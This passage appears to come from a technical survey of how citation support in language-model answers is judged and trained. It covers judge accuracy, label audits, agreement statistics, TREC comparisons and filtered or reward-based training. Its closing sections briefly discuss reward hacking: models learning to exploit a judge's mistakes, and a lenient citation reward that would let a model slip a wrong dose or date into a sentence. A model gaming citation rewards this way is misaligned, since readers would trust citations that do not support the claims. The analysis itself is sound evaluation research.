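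Longer sources are harder for judges to check. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 624 pairs of a claim and a cited web page. All the pairs came from one long report on 25 subjects, in which the team had planted errors. One altered claim described a Taylor series as a finite sum, while the cited textbook defines it as infinite. The models caught most of these errors, from about 86% of the subtlest to nearly all of the plain negations.

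The judges erred mainly by rejecting good citations. Depending on the model, they rejected between 18% and 47% of the claims that the pages did support. F1 for supported claims ranged from 0.65 for the open model GPT-OSS-120B to 0.75 for Claude Opus 4.6, which cost 49 times as much per decision, but the differences were within the margin of error. Only about 115 of the 624 claims were truly supported, so a different report could easily produce a different ranking of the models.

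The planted errors may also have been easier to detect than natural ones. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) shows how much detection depends on the kind of error. Verma altered real citations from American court opinions and legal briefs, then gave 13 models the legal passage and the text of the cited page. When the citation led to an entirely different case, the models detected the error 93% to 100% of the time. When it led to a different page of the same case, they detected only 37% to 61% of the errors in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. They tended to accept a page because it was about the right legal topic, a weakness Hu and colleagues had also found in older models.

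Verma assumed that the original page always supports the passage and that a different page never does. Three legal analysts checked a sample and agreed with these labels in 88% of cases for opinions and 84% for briefs, so some of the supposed misses were probably correct, though that can't account for most of the gap.

With reasoning, GPT-5.4 caught 60% of the wrong pages in court opinions, up from 49% without it. Newer or larger models were not always better judges. Claude Opus 4.6 caught the fewest wrong pages in opinions, 37%, but also wrongly flagged the fewest valid citations, 4%. The much older GPT-4o caught 61% of the wrong pages but wrongly flagged 35% of the valid citations. These models differ largely in how much support they require. Instructing them to check the cited page itself increased both the wrong pages caught and the false alarms.

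A system's attributability can therefore rise or fall when researchers change the judge, even if its answers stay the same.

### Wrong labels in the tests

Some of the human labels in these tests are wrong. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) audited 1,749 examples from 14 datasets, including all eleven in LLM-AggreFact. Four language models judged each example. People then inspected the 344 examples where at least one model disagreed with the human label and three further checks by language models found no fault in that model's reasoning. They found that 117 had the wrong label and 159 were ambiguous, together about 16% of the whole set.

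An ambiguous claim might depend on knowing that the "Red Devils" are Manchester United, which the document doesn't mention. Another might give a figure as "1000" when the source gives 1000.3. The inspectors initially agreed on only 52% of the examples.

Correcting the labels changed the ranking. Before the correction, MiniCheck ranked second of nine models with a macro-F1 of 73.4, just ahead of OpenAI's reasoning model o1 at 72.7. Afterwards, MiniCheck scored 81.2 and ranked fifth, while o1 rose to 85.4. o1 reached 88.7 with nine worked examples in its prompt. MiniCheck was competitive on the LLM-AggreFact datasets but fell well behind on claims that required several steps of reasoning.

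The audit is biased because people only inspected labels that differed from a language model's answer. Mistakes shared by the annotators and all four models went unchecked. Corrections could therefore only bring the labels closer to the models' answers, which makes language models in general look more accurate. Seo and colleagues left the four models out of the ranking for this reason, but models tend to make the same errors, so the others may have benefited too. The 16% figure also doesn't apply to the original datasets, since the team had first filtered out claims that were unclear on their own or copied from the document.

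ExpertQA was among the worst affected. Of its 100 claims in the audit, 14 were ambiguous, and the number labelled unsupported fell from 50 to 29. This probably explains part of the lack of progress on that dataset, because a judge is marked wrong for accepting a claim that annotators mislabelled as unsupported. Those labelling errors don't explain why the two decision models that Hobbs and Hinson tested also rejected 30% and 37% of ExpertQA's supported claims. Those rejections may be due to missing evidence, since the annotators could consult whole web pages and the judges get excerpts. Evidence-based question answering largely avoids that problem, because the model, the judge and the annotator all work only from the source in the prompt.

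## How well the scores agree with people and with stronger models

A support judge's error rates on a public benchmark may not hold for the answers and sources in evidence-based question answering. Schimanski and colleagues therefore checked attributability against human judgement. They had people read sentences that the automatic judges had passed, and they compared average scores with average ratings from people and from GPT-4.

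### Sentences that the judges had passed

Two annotators from a group of four researchers checked whether the source supported the sentence in each of 300 random sentence-source pairs from the filtered training data. They agreed that it did in 283 pairs (94.3%) and that it didn't in 6 (2.0%). They disagreed on the other 11 (3.7%).

So when both judges pass a sentence of this kind, they are usually right. The check can't measure how often they wrongly reject one, because the sample contained no rejected sentences. The attributability filter had removed 717 of 1,386 answers, and some of those may have been removed wrongly.

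The result is also only weak evidence that the judges catch unsupported sentences. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote these answers, and their sources probably supported most of the sentences to begin with. If the true share was 90%, judges that passed 85% of the supported sentences would produce a set in which 95% of sentences were supported, about what the annotators found, even if they passed 40% of the unsupported ones.

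The annotators' agreement with each other has a similar weakness. They gave the same verdict on 96.3% of pairs, but two people who almost always answer "supported" will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, given how often each person uses each label. For the 300 pairs, $p_o$ is 0.963 and $p_e$ is about 0.926, so kappa is about 0.50. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa because it drops sharply when nearly all items in a sample have the same label. The annotators may well have been careful, but the sample has too few unsupported sentences to show whether they would agree on which ones are unsupported.

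### Correlations between averages

The comparison of averages covered eight settings, each being one model in one state of training. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had one setting each. Llama-2-13b-chat and Zephyr-7b-β had three each: as released, after training on the unfiltered data, and after training on the filtered data. Researchers rated 320 answers, ten from each setting on each of the four test sets, with one researcher per answer. A later version of GPT-4 rated 1,400 answers, 25 from each of 14 settings on each test set. The raters checked whether the source supported each sentence, allowing rewording but not completely new details.

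| Comparison | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|
| People and attributability score | 0.821 |
| GPT-4 and attributability score | 0.917 |
| People and GPT-4 | 0.871 |

A Pearson correlation is 1 when two sets of figures lie on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation. The correlation with human ratings uses only 32 averages (8 settings on each of 4 test sets), although the raters must have judged around a thousand sentences. With 32 points, a correlation of 0.821 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.66 to 0.91, even if the points are independent.

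Each human average also covers only ten answers, so chance differences between answers may have lowered the correlation. Each GPT-4 average covers 25 answers, and GPT-4 rated more settings, which may be why its ratings correlate more strongly with the score. The figures therefore don't show that the score agrees better with GPT-4 than with people.

Schimanski and colleagues used one rater for each of the 320 answers, partly because their annotators had agreed so often on the 300 pairs. But nearly all of those pairs were supported. The 320 answers include many poor ones from Llama and Zephyr, and a second rater might have disagreed more often on those.

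Two other features of the comparison make a high correlation easy to get. The averages range from about 2% for untrained Zephyr on ClimateQA to 86% for GPT-4 on the synthetic questions, and even a mediocre judge can tell such extremes apart. Many of the low scores also come from missing or malformed references, which a simple program can detect. If the human raters counted those sentences as unsupported too, as the definition requires, some of the agreement doesn't reflect an ability to judge support. A better test would use only sentences with valid references and compute the correlation within each test set. Schimanski and colleagues published their annotations, so other researchers could run this test and also compute the agreement on single sentences.

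### Good averages from poor verdicts

A small invented example shows how far averages and single verdicts can come apart. Four systems write 100 sentences each, and a judge passes 30% of the unsupported sentences and rejects 30% of the supported ones:

| System | Supported sentences | Sentences the judge passes | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 38 | 30 |
| B | 40 | 46 | 30 |
| C | 60 | 54 | 30 |
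| D | 80 | 62 | 30 |

The judge ranks the systems correctly, and its scores correlate perfectly with the true scores (a correlation of exactly 1). Yet 120 of its 400 verdicts are wrong, and its kappa is only 0.40. Its scores also put A and D 24 points apart, when the true gap is 60.

The ranking is right only because the judge makes the same kinds of errors at the same rates on every system. If B's unsupported sentences shared more words with their sources, the judge might pass 60% of them instead of 30%. B would then rank first with 64 passed sentences, ahead of a system with twice as many supported sentences, and the correlation would fall to 0.68.

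### Verdict by verdict

Gao and colleagues compared ALCE's individual verdicts, which come from the entailment model TRUE, with human judgments. Paid annotators judged three systems' answers to randomly chosen questions from ASQA and ELI5. ALCE's verdicts matched the human labels in 85.1% of cases for citation recall and 77.6% for citation precision, with kappas of 0.698 and 0.525.

When scoring citation recall, ALCE caught 82.3% of the insufficiently supported sentences, and 84.2% of the sentences it flagged were insufficiently supported. Its precision scores were less reliable. About a third of the citations it flagged as irrelevant were ones people considered useful, mainly because TRUE can't recognise partial support. Attributability is closest to citation recall, so the 85% for recall is a rough guide to how often its verdicts might match people's, though it relies on different judges.

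The averages for citation recall agreed much better than the single verdicts:

| System | ASQA, people | ASQA, ALCE | ELI5, people | ELI5, ALCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 74.7 | 75.3 | 50.8 | 52.8 |
| ChatGPT, best of four answers | 79.3 | 83.9 | 59.7 | 63.0 |
| Vicuna-13B | 51.6 | 50.3 | 13.4 | 13.6 |

For plain ChatGPT and Vicuna, the automatic and human averages differ by at most two points, because false passes and false rejections nearly cancel out. The gap is larger for the system that wrote four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest automatic citation recall. On ASQA, this raised ALCE's score by 8.6 points but the human score by only 4.6. Choosing answers by a judge's verdicts also selects for answers that the judge overrates. The same could happen when researchers use one judge both to select training data and to score the trained model.

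### The TREC 2024 comparison

The largest comparison comes from TREC 2024, where Thakur and colleagues collected 10,907 human judgements of the answers that 45 submissions gave to 36 questions. Judges trained by NIST gave each sentence and its first cited passage one of the three support labels, and GPT-4o labelled the same pairs. For 22 questions, the human judges worked without seeing GPT-4o's labels, and for the other 14, they saw its label first and could change it. The kappas and overall scores below are calculated from the published label counts and agreement rates, with half a point for partial support.

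| | From scratch | With GPT-4o's label shown |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements | 6,742 | 4,165 |
| Same label | 56% | 72% |
| Kappa | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| Overall score, people | 53% | 56% |
| Overall score, GPT-4o | 64% | 65% |

GPT-4o was more lenient than people. Working from scratch, people chose "no support" for 35% of the pairs and GPT-4o for only 18%.

Three labels leave more room for disagreement than the two that attributability uses. If partial support counts as no support, people and GPT-4o agree in about 74% of the from-scratch cases, with a kappa of 0.47. Under this two-way split, GPT-4o accepts about 27% of the pairs that people reject and rejects about 26% of the pairs that people accept, so it is not much more accurate than the hypothetical judge described above.

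As in the invented example, GPT-4o and people agreed much more closely on the ranking of systems. Thakur and colleagues measured this agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of systems that both judges put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau was above 0.79 in each comparison, so, ignoring ties, GPT-4o reversed people's order for at most about 100 of the 990 possible pairs. In one reversal, people gave a submission built on GPT-4o a weighted precision of 0.610 and the organisers' Llama 3.1 baseline 0.568, while GPT-4o gave them 0.699 and 0.731.

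#### Seeing the model's label first

The increase in exact agreement from 56% to 72% may be partly due to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a suggested answer. The questions also differed between the two conditions, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from showing the label. The sharpest conflicts, where GPT-4o chose full support and people chose none, were about as common from scratch (5.9%) as with the label shown (6.3%). This pattern is consistent with anchoring, since people apparently still overruled obvious mistakes but went along with GPT-4o more often in borderline cases.

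When people see a model's label before giving their own, their agreement with it is poor evidence of the model's accuracy, because the model influenced the labels used to check it. Showing them the label may still be a sensible way to save their time.

#### Who was right when they disagreed

Thakur and colleagues also took 537 pairs on which GPT-4o and the NIST judge had disagreed, and had another person and the model Llama 3.1 405B label them from scratch:

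| New judge and original condition | Kappa with GPT-4o | Kappa with the NIST judge |
|---|---|---|
| Person, from scratch | 0.29 | −0.03 |
| Person, GPT-4o's label shown | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3.1, from scratch | 0.60 | −0.20 |
| Llama 3.1, GPT-4o's label shown | 0.46 | −0.06 |

The new human judge's label matched GPT-4o's in just over half of the cases and the NIST judge's in about a third. Thakur and colleagues conclude that models can be a reliable alternative to people for this task.

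The human judges made some plain mistakes. A NIST judge chose "no support" for a statement that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated, although the cited passage gives both ages as 19. A NIST judge also chose full support for a sentence about Harry Styles, whom the passage doesn't mention. Thakur and colleagues suspect that judges sometimes relied on what they already knew. GPT-4o made different mistakes, such as treating security specialists as police or overlooking details at the end of a sentence.

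Still, the conclusion rests on one additional person, who may have been lenient. That person chose full support for half of the 537 pairs, while the NIST judges chose no support for 47% of them. A lenient judge will tend to agree with GPT-4o more than with a stricter judge, whether or not the passages justify it. Llama's agreement with GPT-4o is weak additional evidence, because language models often make the same errors.

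Suppose the new judge was always right and would also have confirmed every label on which GPT-4o and the NIST judges, working from scratch, agreed. GPT-4o would then be right in about 78% of all cases (the 56% where they agreed plus 51% of the remaining 44%), and the NIST judges in about 70%. GPT-4o would be at least as good as one trained person working quickly through thousands of pairs, but it would still get more than one label in five wrong.

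### Newer checks

The 2025 track repeated the comparison with the open model GPT-OSS-120B in place of GPT-4o. Upadhyay and colleagues again found a high rank correlation between the automatic and human scores of whole submissions, and the scores were also close in value. They call the model a reliable substitute for people in scoring whole submissions. As in 2024, scores on individual questions varied more.

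Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, checked individual verdicts on a harder task. Their method traces citation errors in AI research systems, where several agents pass information to one another before one writes the report. GPT-5 mini finds the text that a sentence relies on, tests whether that text supports the sentence, and checks whether the citations carried over. These steps produce a label such as "hallucination" or "insufficient citations".

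To validate the method, two graduate students independently assigned one of six labels to each of 50 sentences, and a third settled disagreements. Labeling took about ten minutes per sentence. The two students agreed with each other with a kappa of 0.71. The method matched the final labels on 38 of the 50 sentences (76%), with a kappa of 0.62. Because the sample is small, the true match rate could plausibly be anywhere from 63% to 86%.

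The method seems to come close to human agreement, but the comparison somewhat favours it. The students' kappa measures agreement between two people's labels, both containing mistakes, while the method's kappa measures its agreement with labels in which a third person had already corrected some of those mistakes.

Agreement can be much higher on other tasks. *Verified Misguidance* (2026), a study of citation failures in models that search the web, used the small model GPT-4o mini to sort items along five dimensions. Three people labelled 200 samples for each dimension, and the model's kappa with their majority label was between 0.788 and 0.879. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison with TREC, but the range from 0.33 to 0.88 suggests that a judge needs to be checked separately on each task.

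How closely a judge appears to agree with people also depends on the statistic used. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 language models as judges, and 36 of them reached a correlation of 0.80 with people. Only 27 of those 36 also reached the top tier for kappa. The average kappa between two people was 0.801. The attributability score's correlation of 0.821 is above the 0.80 threshold, but Schimanski and colleagues don't report its kappa. Raw agreement can also overstate how well a judge matches people. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the human label in 84.9% of cases on one benchmark, but its kappa was 0.511.

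### Judges from the writer's own model family

Using a stronger model to check a score can introduce self-preference bias, which *Beyond the Surface* (2025) defines as the tendency of language models to favour their own responses when judging. The bias can extend to related models. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges tended to give higher scores to other models from their own family, while Llama and Mistral judges did not.

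The Flan-T5 models that judge attributability wrote none of the answers. GPT-4, however, rated its own answers, those of GPT-3.5, and those of ten settings trained on GPT-written text. Zephyr as released had also learned from such text, so Llama as released is the only one of the 14 settings with no known connection to GPT models. GPT models also wrote the sources in the synthetic test set.

The correlation of 0.917 doesn't rule out favouritism by GPT-4, which might even have raised it. The trained settings scored higher on attributability than the untrained models, so any extra credit from GPT-4 would have moved their ratings in the same direction. The human ratings are better evidence, since people have no model family to favour. If GPT-4's ratings exceeded the human ratings by more for GPT-3.5's answers than for those of Llama as released, that would suggest bias.

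A judge may give its own model family higher scores because it favours that family or because the family writes better answers. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) discusses several studies that try to separate the two. The human scores from TREC 2024 allow a rough test. GPT-4o's weighted precision was on average 11 points above the human score for the six submissions whose names include GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini and no other model family, and 12 points above for four submissions named after Llama 3 models. This comparison shows no sign that GPT-4o favoured its own family, but it is small and relies on submission names. Checking a sentence against a passage may also leave less room for a judge's taste than choosing the better of two answers.

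Validation should still cover the model families that the judge will rate. Hirsch and colleagues took all 50 of their validation sentences from one system, Nvidia's AI-Q, then used GPT-5 mini to judge another system, MS-Agent, whose agents run on GPT-5 models. The validation can't show whether GPT-5 mini is equally strict with text from its own family.

### Source quality rests on its labels

Schimanski and colleagues did not compare source quality with human ratings. The score follows from the relevance labels without further judgement, so people could only check the labels.

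Such a check could matter, because people often disagree about relevance. *NormasTCU* (2026), a Brazilian Portuguese dataset for testing search, reports weighted kappas of 0.55 to 0.73 between human annotators. The kappas between people and language models were lower, at 0.32 to 0.53, partly because the models labeled too many documents relevant. At TREC 2025, the best automatic systems matched human assessors on 30% to 34% of relevance grades, which ranged from 0 to 4.

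Those annotators graded documents from real searches, which are harder to label than the random irrelevant sources in the tests for source quality. If researchers replace the random sources with near misses, they will first need to measure agreement on the labels.

### Ranking systems and trusting a single verdict

The evidence supports using attributability to rank systems whose scores are far apart. On the synthetic questions, GPT-4 scored 86% and Zephyr 13%, and no plausible error by the judges could reverse that order. A gap of a few points is less reliable because a judge may be more lenient towards one system than another. At TREC 2024, GPT-4o, acting as a judge, scored one submission about 4 points above the human score and another about 18 points above it. More questions would reduce chance variation but not this uneven leniency. GPT-4's six-point lead over GPT-3.5 on the search-engine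 questions might therefore come from the judges.

A correlation doesn't justify reading a score as the true share of supported sentences. To estimate that share, someone has to measure how often the judges wrongly pass and wrongly reject sentences from the system being scored, then correct the score for those errors. A few hundred human labels would give a rough correction if they cover both passed and rejected sentences.

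Single verdicts are less reliable still. If each verdict has an 85.1% chance of being right, as in ALCE, and errors are independent, all four verdicts on a four-sentence answer will be right only 52% of the time. At 74%, the rate at which GPT-4o agreed with the NIST judges, that falls to 30%. A failed verdict is a reason to open the source, but when the answer matters, a reader should open it even after a pass.

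Filtering training data also depends on single verdicts, but many wrong rejections are acceptable because each only removes a usable example. Wrong passes do more harm because the model learns from them. In the check of 300 synthetic pairs that had passed the filter, annotators agreed that only 2% were unsupported.

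## Using the two scores to select training data

Schimanski and colleagues used their two scores to improve models as well as to evaluate them. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write example answers, discarded those that scored badly, and trained smaller open models on the rest. Other researchers have since trained models directly on similar scores, using a judge's verdicts as rewards.

### From 2,143 examples to 669

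The researchers named their dataset SynSciQA, for Synthetic Scientific Question Answering. GPT-4 listed over 100 topics and wrote 25 questions on each. For every question, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote three paragraphs of two to four sentences in the style of a book or research article, and made up an author, year and page number for each. A GPT model then answered the question from a prompt containing some of these paragraphs and others on different topics. GPT-3.5 produced about 75% of the data. The researchers divided the topics between training and testing, which left 2,143 examples for training.

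The first filter kept only answers with a source quality of 1. The second kept only those in which both support judges passed every sentence.

| Dataset | Filter | Examples | Sentences per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynSciQA | none | 2,143 | 4.28 |
| SynSciQA+ | source quality of 1 | 1,386 | 4.20 |
| SynSciQA++ | source quality of 1 and full attributability | 669 | 3.87 |

Fewer than a third of the GPT answers remained after filtering. A single rejected sentence removes the whole answer, so most of their sentences may still have been good. If the judges passed 84% of sentences and their verdicts were independent, only about half of all four-sentence answers would pass, which is roughly the share that passed the second filter. Long answers are more likely to fail, so the remaining ones are shorter. Correct refusals have no attributability score, but the filter presumably kept them, since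 Llama learned to decline from this data.

### Four test sets

The four test sets differ from the training data to different degrees. The 539 synthetic test questions are closest, since the same procedure produced them on other topics. The 106 search-engine questions use the same prompt structure, but they are everyday questions and their sources are web pages. The 110 ChatReport prompts each contain ten passages from company reports, and many of the passages start or stop mid-sentence. The 261 ClimateQA prompts contain passages with their own citations, such as "(Terada and Minobe, 2018)", which a model might copy instead of citing the passage itself.

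Before any training, the models had these attributability scores, in percent:

| Model | Synthetic | Search engine | ChatReport | ClimateQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86.28 | 60.34 | 61.22 | 28.01 |
| GPT-3.5 | 64.93 | 54.68 | 46.73 | 18.93 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 25.01 | 9.67 | 10.54 | 2.13 |
| Zephyr-7b-β | 13.01 | 5.29 | 5.22 | 2.30 |

All four models date from 2023, so these figures are now mainly of historical interest. At the time, they showed that a general test of instruction following was a poor predictor of performance on this task. On MT-Bench, one such test, Zephyr did about as well as GPT-3.5 and better than a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, but on this task it mostly did worse than the 13-billion-parameter Llama model.

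### Better data or more data

Schimanski and colleagues trained Llama and Zephyr with QLoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original model unchanged. Each run took about one hour on one graphics processor and lasted five epochs (passes through the data), and they scored the model after each epoch. To separate the effect of quality from that of quantity, they drew random subsets of 669 examples from SynSciQA and SynSciQA+. This let them compare three sets of equal size but different quality, and each subset with the full set it came from.

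In one comparison with fully reported scores, attributability averaged 81% over the five epochs after training on the filtered examples in SynSciQA++, and 56% after training on the same number of unfiltered examples. The models trained on SynSciQA++ did about as well as GPT-4 or better on the synthetic and search-engine questions. GPT-3.5 had written most of their training answers, but the filters had removed the worst ones. On ChatReport and ClimateQA, the trained models were comparable to GPT-3.5. For ClimateQA, this was a big improvement on about 2%, though roughly four sentences in five still failed.

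The researchers tested whether the differences could be due to chance. The table gives the p-values, where a small value means that chance is an unlikely explanation:

| Comparison | Attributability | Source quality |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered: 669 or 2,143 examples | 0.32 | 0.58 |
| Source quality filter: 669 or 1,386 examples | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| 669 examples: unfiltered or source quality filter | 0.003 | below 0.001 |
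| 669 examples: source quality filter or both filters | below 0.001 | 0.13 |
| 669 examples: unfiltered or both filters | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |

More data of the same quality did not significantly improve results, but better data did, so the researchers concluded that quality matters more than quantity. The source quality filter improved both scores. Adding the attributability filter clearly improved only attributability.

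The p-values overstate the evidence because the tests treat the scores after the five epochs as separate observations, when these scores come from successive stages of one training run. If a random subset of 669 examples happened to be unusually good, all five scores would be high. The scores on all four test sets also come from that same run. The size and consistency of the difference are better evidence. In 75% of the comparisons of attributability, the fully filtered set came first, the partly filtered set second and the unfiltered set last.

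The finding about quantity is weaker. The larger sets were only two or three times the size of the smaller ones, and the lack of a significant improvement doesn't rule one out. The experiment also covered only two models and one prompt. Still, it supports choosing 669 checked examples over 2,143 unchecked ones for this narrow task. A few hundred may be enough to teach a chat model to cite after every sentence and stay close to the source.

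More data clearly helped with a related task, finding the sentences that support an answer after another model has written it. Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2025) trained models to do this in *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering*. They gave a large model some Wikipedia sentences and had it write a question and answer based on them, so they knew the supporting sentences in advance. Accuracy kept improving as they added examples, up to about a million. On questions that combine facts from several articles, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters trained on this data scored an F1 of 78.2, compared with 52.5 for a model 70 times as large without this training.

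Their results also support the case for quality. The small model reached only 56.1 when it was trained on the same number of examples but models had instead labelled the supporting sentences of existing answers. Adding more clean data may still help, since the comparison between 669 and 1,386 examples was too small to rule that out.

### Transfer and overfitting

Training raised the scores on all four test sets, so what the models learned from synthetic science questions carried over to web pages and company reports. But all the test sets use the same prompt as training, so this doesn't show that the skill carries over to other instructions.

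Schimanski and colleagues also asked whether a team without test data for its own field could use the synthetic questions to decide when to stop training. Across all training sets and epochs, scores on the synthetic questions correlated at 0.91 or more with scores on each of the other test sets. This supports using the synthetic questions to choose between training sets. Choosing between epochs is harder because the scores are so close, ranging only from 78.2% to 81.9% in the example with an average of 81%. The high correlations could come mostly from the gap between filtered and unfiltered data, so they don't show that the synthetic questions can pick the best of five similar versions.

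In most settings, scores tended to fall as the number of training epochs rose, so it matters when training stops. The decline is a sign of overfitting, in which a model learns peculiarities of its training examples that don't help elsewhere. It was no worse on the real data than on the synthetic questions.

### The same judges select and score

The two Flan-T5 judges that selected the 669 examples also scored the trained models, so the result is partly circular. If the judges tend to accept any sentence that reuses the wording of its source, the filter would keep such sentences and the model would learn to write them. Its attributability score would then rise even if the sources supported no more of what it wrote than before.

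Source quality doesn't depend on these judges, but selecting for it may have taught the models to cite fewer sources. On ClimateQA, Zephyr cited an average of 3.49 different sources per answer after training on the unfiltered data and 2.70 after training on SynSciQA++. Its answers were also shorter, with 4.26 sentences instead of 5.20.

The human checks partly answer the objection. Annotators confirmed nearly all the sentences they read from SynSciQA++, so the models learned from mostly good examples. Human ratings of finished answers, including answers from trained models, also correlated with the automatic scores. A more informative test would compare how much filtering raised the human ratings with how much it raised the automatic scores. The published annotations, which include 40 rated answers for each setting, would allow this comparison.

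They also rescored the models using only correctly formatted sentences. Training still improved attributability in every setting, so the models had learned more than where to put a reference. But the same judges did the rescoring, so the result doesn't answer the objection about circularity.

When Gao and colleagues used ALCE's judge to pick the best of four ChatGPT answers, human scores on ASQA rose only about half as much as the judge's scores. That fraction might be higher or lower when a model trains on the selected answers, so the best check is to score the trained model with a different judge.

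### A different judge and a different model

Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *C2-Cite*, provide such a check. They trained Llama3-8B on each of the three SynSciQA sets and tested it on ALCE, which uses the TRUE judge. The figures are averages over three groups of questions:

| Method | Citation F1 | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only, no training | 35.3 | 22.1 |
| Training on SynSciQA | 19.7 | 21.3 |
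| Training on SynSciQA+ | 25.6 | 21.6 |
| Training on SynSciQA++ | 32.8 | 22.1 |
| C2-Cite method on SynSciQA++ | 53.2 | 24.3 |

Filtering again helped, even though it made the training set smaller, and this time the scores came from TRUE, a judge that had not been used to select the data. TRUE may share some weaknesses with the Flan-T5 judges, but this is the best available evidence that the benefit of filtering is real.

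However, all three trained models cited worse than the same model with only a prompt. Yu and colleagues conclude that carefully constructed data "may not guarantee optimal performance". Some of the shortfall probably arises because SynSciQA trains a model to cite one source per sentence by author and year, while ALCE uses numbers and allows several citations. On questions whose answers are lists, the model trained on SynSciQA++ scored higher than the prompted model, 25.6 to 14.3.

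C2-Cite uses the same data but changes how the model represents a citation. A model normally represents a marker such as "[2]" the same way whatever the second document contains. C2-Cite replaces the marker with a single symbol whose internal representation is the average of those of all the words in that document. While the model writes, a small classifier predicts whether a citation should come next. If so, the model picks the document that best matches what it has just written. Without the document-based representation, citation F1 on ASQA fell from 75.3 to 48.8, close to the 47.1 from ordinary training on SynSciQA++, so the data had not been the main obstacle.

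Yu and colleagues also found that a model trained on SynSciQA++ answered less accurately than one trained on the same answers with the citations removed. They suspect the citation marks disturb patterns the model learned earlier and draw its attention away from the content.

### Citation scores as rewards

A filter only determines which examples a model sees, while a reward also affects how strongly training encourages or discourages each thing the model writes. In *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) gave a model 0.2 points for each sentence that was entailed by the passages it cited, and subtracted 0.2 for each sentence that was not. They scored each citation the same way, by whether it was useful, and each expected fact by whether the answer contained it.

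The researchers first trained their model, Llama-2-7B, on ChatGPT's answers. They then used the rewards in two stages. In the first, the model wrote several versions of each sentence and trained on the answers with the highest rewards. In the second, reinforcement learning made highly rewarded text more likely. On ELI5, citation recall rose from 49.7 to 60.9 and citation precision from 45.7 to 60.2, while correctness fell from 12.0 to 11.5.

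The model improved at whatever the researchers rewarded. In a separate experiment, dropping the reward for correctness lowered the share of expected answers the model found on list questions from 17.5% to 12.6%. Dropping the citation rewards lowered citation recall on ASQA from 77.7 to 49.5. With all the rewards in place, the share of supported sentences on ExpertQA rose from 51.3% to 66.1%, but the share of factually correct claims rose only from 83.5% to 83.8%. Better citations make an answer easier to check, which is useful even if the answer is no more accurate.

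The trained model's answers also stayed closer to the wording of the passages. Of the citation errors found in 30 answers, 63% came from misreading the passages and 32% were irrelevant or redundant citations. Some of these irrelevant citations occurred when none of the passages was relevant and the model answered from parametric knowledge but still cited them.

### A model that selects its own examples

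Huang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Large Language Model Attribution through Self-Improving*, introduced START, a method that does not use a stronger model. Llama-2-13b first writes an answer from parametric knowledge, then writes documents that contain the answer's claims, so the correct citations are already known. After training on these examples, the model goes through three rounds of writing several answers to each question and training on the best. An answer qualifies only if TRUE classifies every statement as supported, and the most complete qualifying answers tend to be selected. The model also trains on rejected answers as examples of what to avoid.

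The share of answers that qualified rose from 42.5% in the first round to 95.9% in the third. On ELI5, citation F1 rose from 10.0 to 65.6, but correctness fell from 11.9 to 9.6. On ASQA, citation F1 rose from 23.5 to 80.0 and correctness from 39.2 to 44.2.

TRUE both selected the training answers and scored the results, so the objection about circularity applies more strongly here than to a single round of filtering. But people also read 30 answers from the final model and found 76.2% of the statements fully supported, compared with 58.4% for a model trained with the fine-grained rewards described above. TRUE's figures, averaged over the three sets of questions, were 66.2% and 52.0%. People thus scored both models higher than TRUE did, with a slightly larger gap between them. If START had mainly learned to exploit TRUE's mistakes, its human score should have been lower than its automatic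 one. The sample is small, though, and people didn't rate the model's earlier versions, so we can't tell how much of the large rise from 10.0 they would confirm.

### Separate judges for training and testing

The simplest remedy is to use one judge for training and another for the final score. Yan and colleagues did this for CAGE, a system that maps the evidence before writing an answer. To build the training data, they had one language model propose links between documents and possible statements, and another check that the documents supported each statement. This produced about 7,800 evidence maps and 2,300 answers. They scored the finished system with TRUE, a different judge.

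With the map, the citation score of GPT-5.5 on ASQA rose from 70.7 to 92.3, and that of Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 73.2 to 94.5. When the researchers split the answers into small facts, the share that the retrieved documents did not support fell from 38.0% to 7.2% for GPT-5.5 and from 40.9% to 5.8% for Claude. Correctness fell by about five points for both. Neither large model received any extra training, so neither could have learned to write answers that TRUE scores highly. However, the small model that makes the maps might have learned to produce the kind that the model checking them tends to accept.

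Small models trained with rewards can get higher citation scores than much larger ones. *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes one such training method, whose second stage uses equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. In Yan and colleagues' tests on ASQA, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way had a citation score of 81.9, compared with 70.7 for GPT-5.5 without a map. The smaller model's correctness score was lower, at 47.2 compared with 66.2 for GPT-5.5.

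### What the reward leaves open

Recent systems define their citation rewards in detail, and those details determine which faults are penalized. *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains a model to write research reports, bases part of the reward on the share of citations that point to a real retrieved passage. An invented source therefore lowers the reward, which the original formula for source quality did not ensure. Another part of the reward gives each claim full, half or no credit, depending on how well the cited text supports it. Uncited claims lose credit only if a judge decides that they needed a citation.

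*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) bases 60% of its reward on the content of the citations and 40% on their form, so a report with perfectly formed citations that support nothing could still earn up to 0.4. Its instructions to the judge are also lenient, since a statement counts as fully supported if the cited text supports "most information" in it. A model could add a wrong dose or date to an otherwise accurate sentence without losing any reward.

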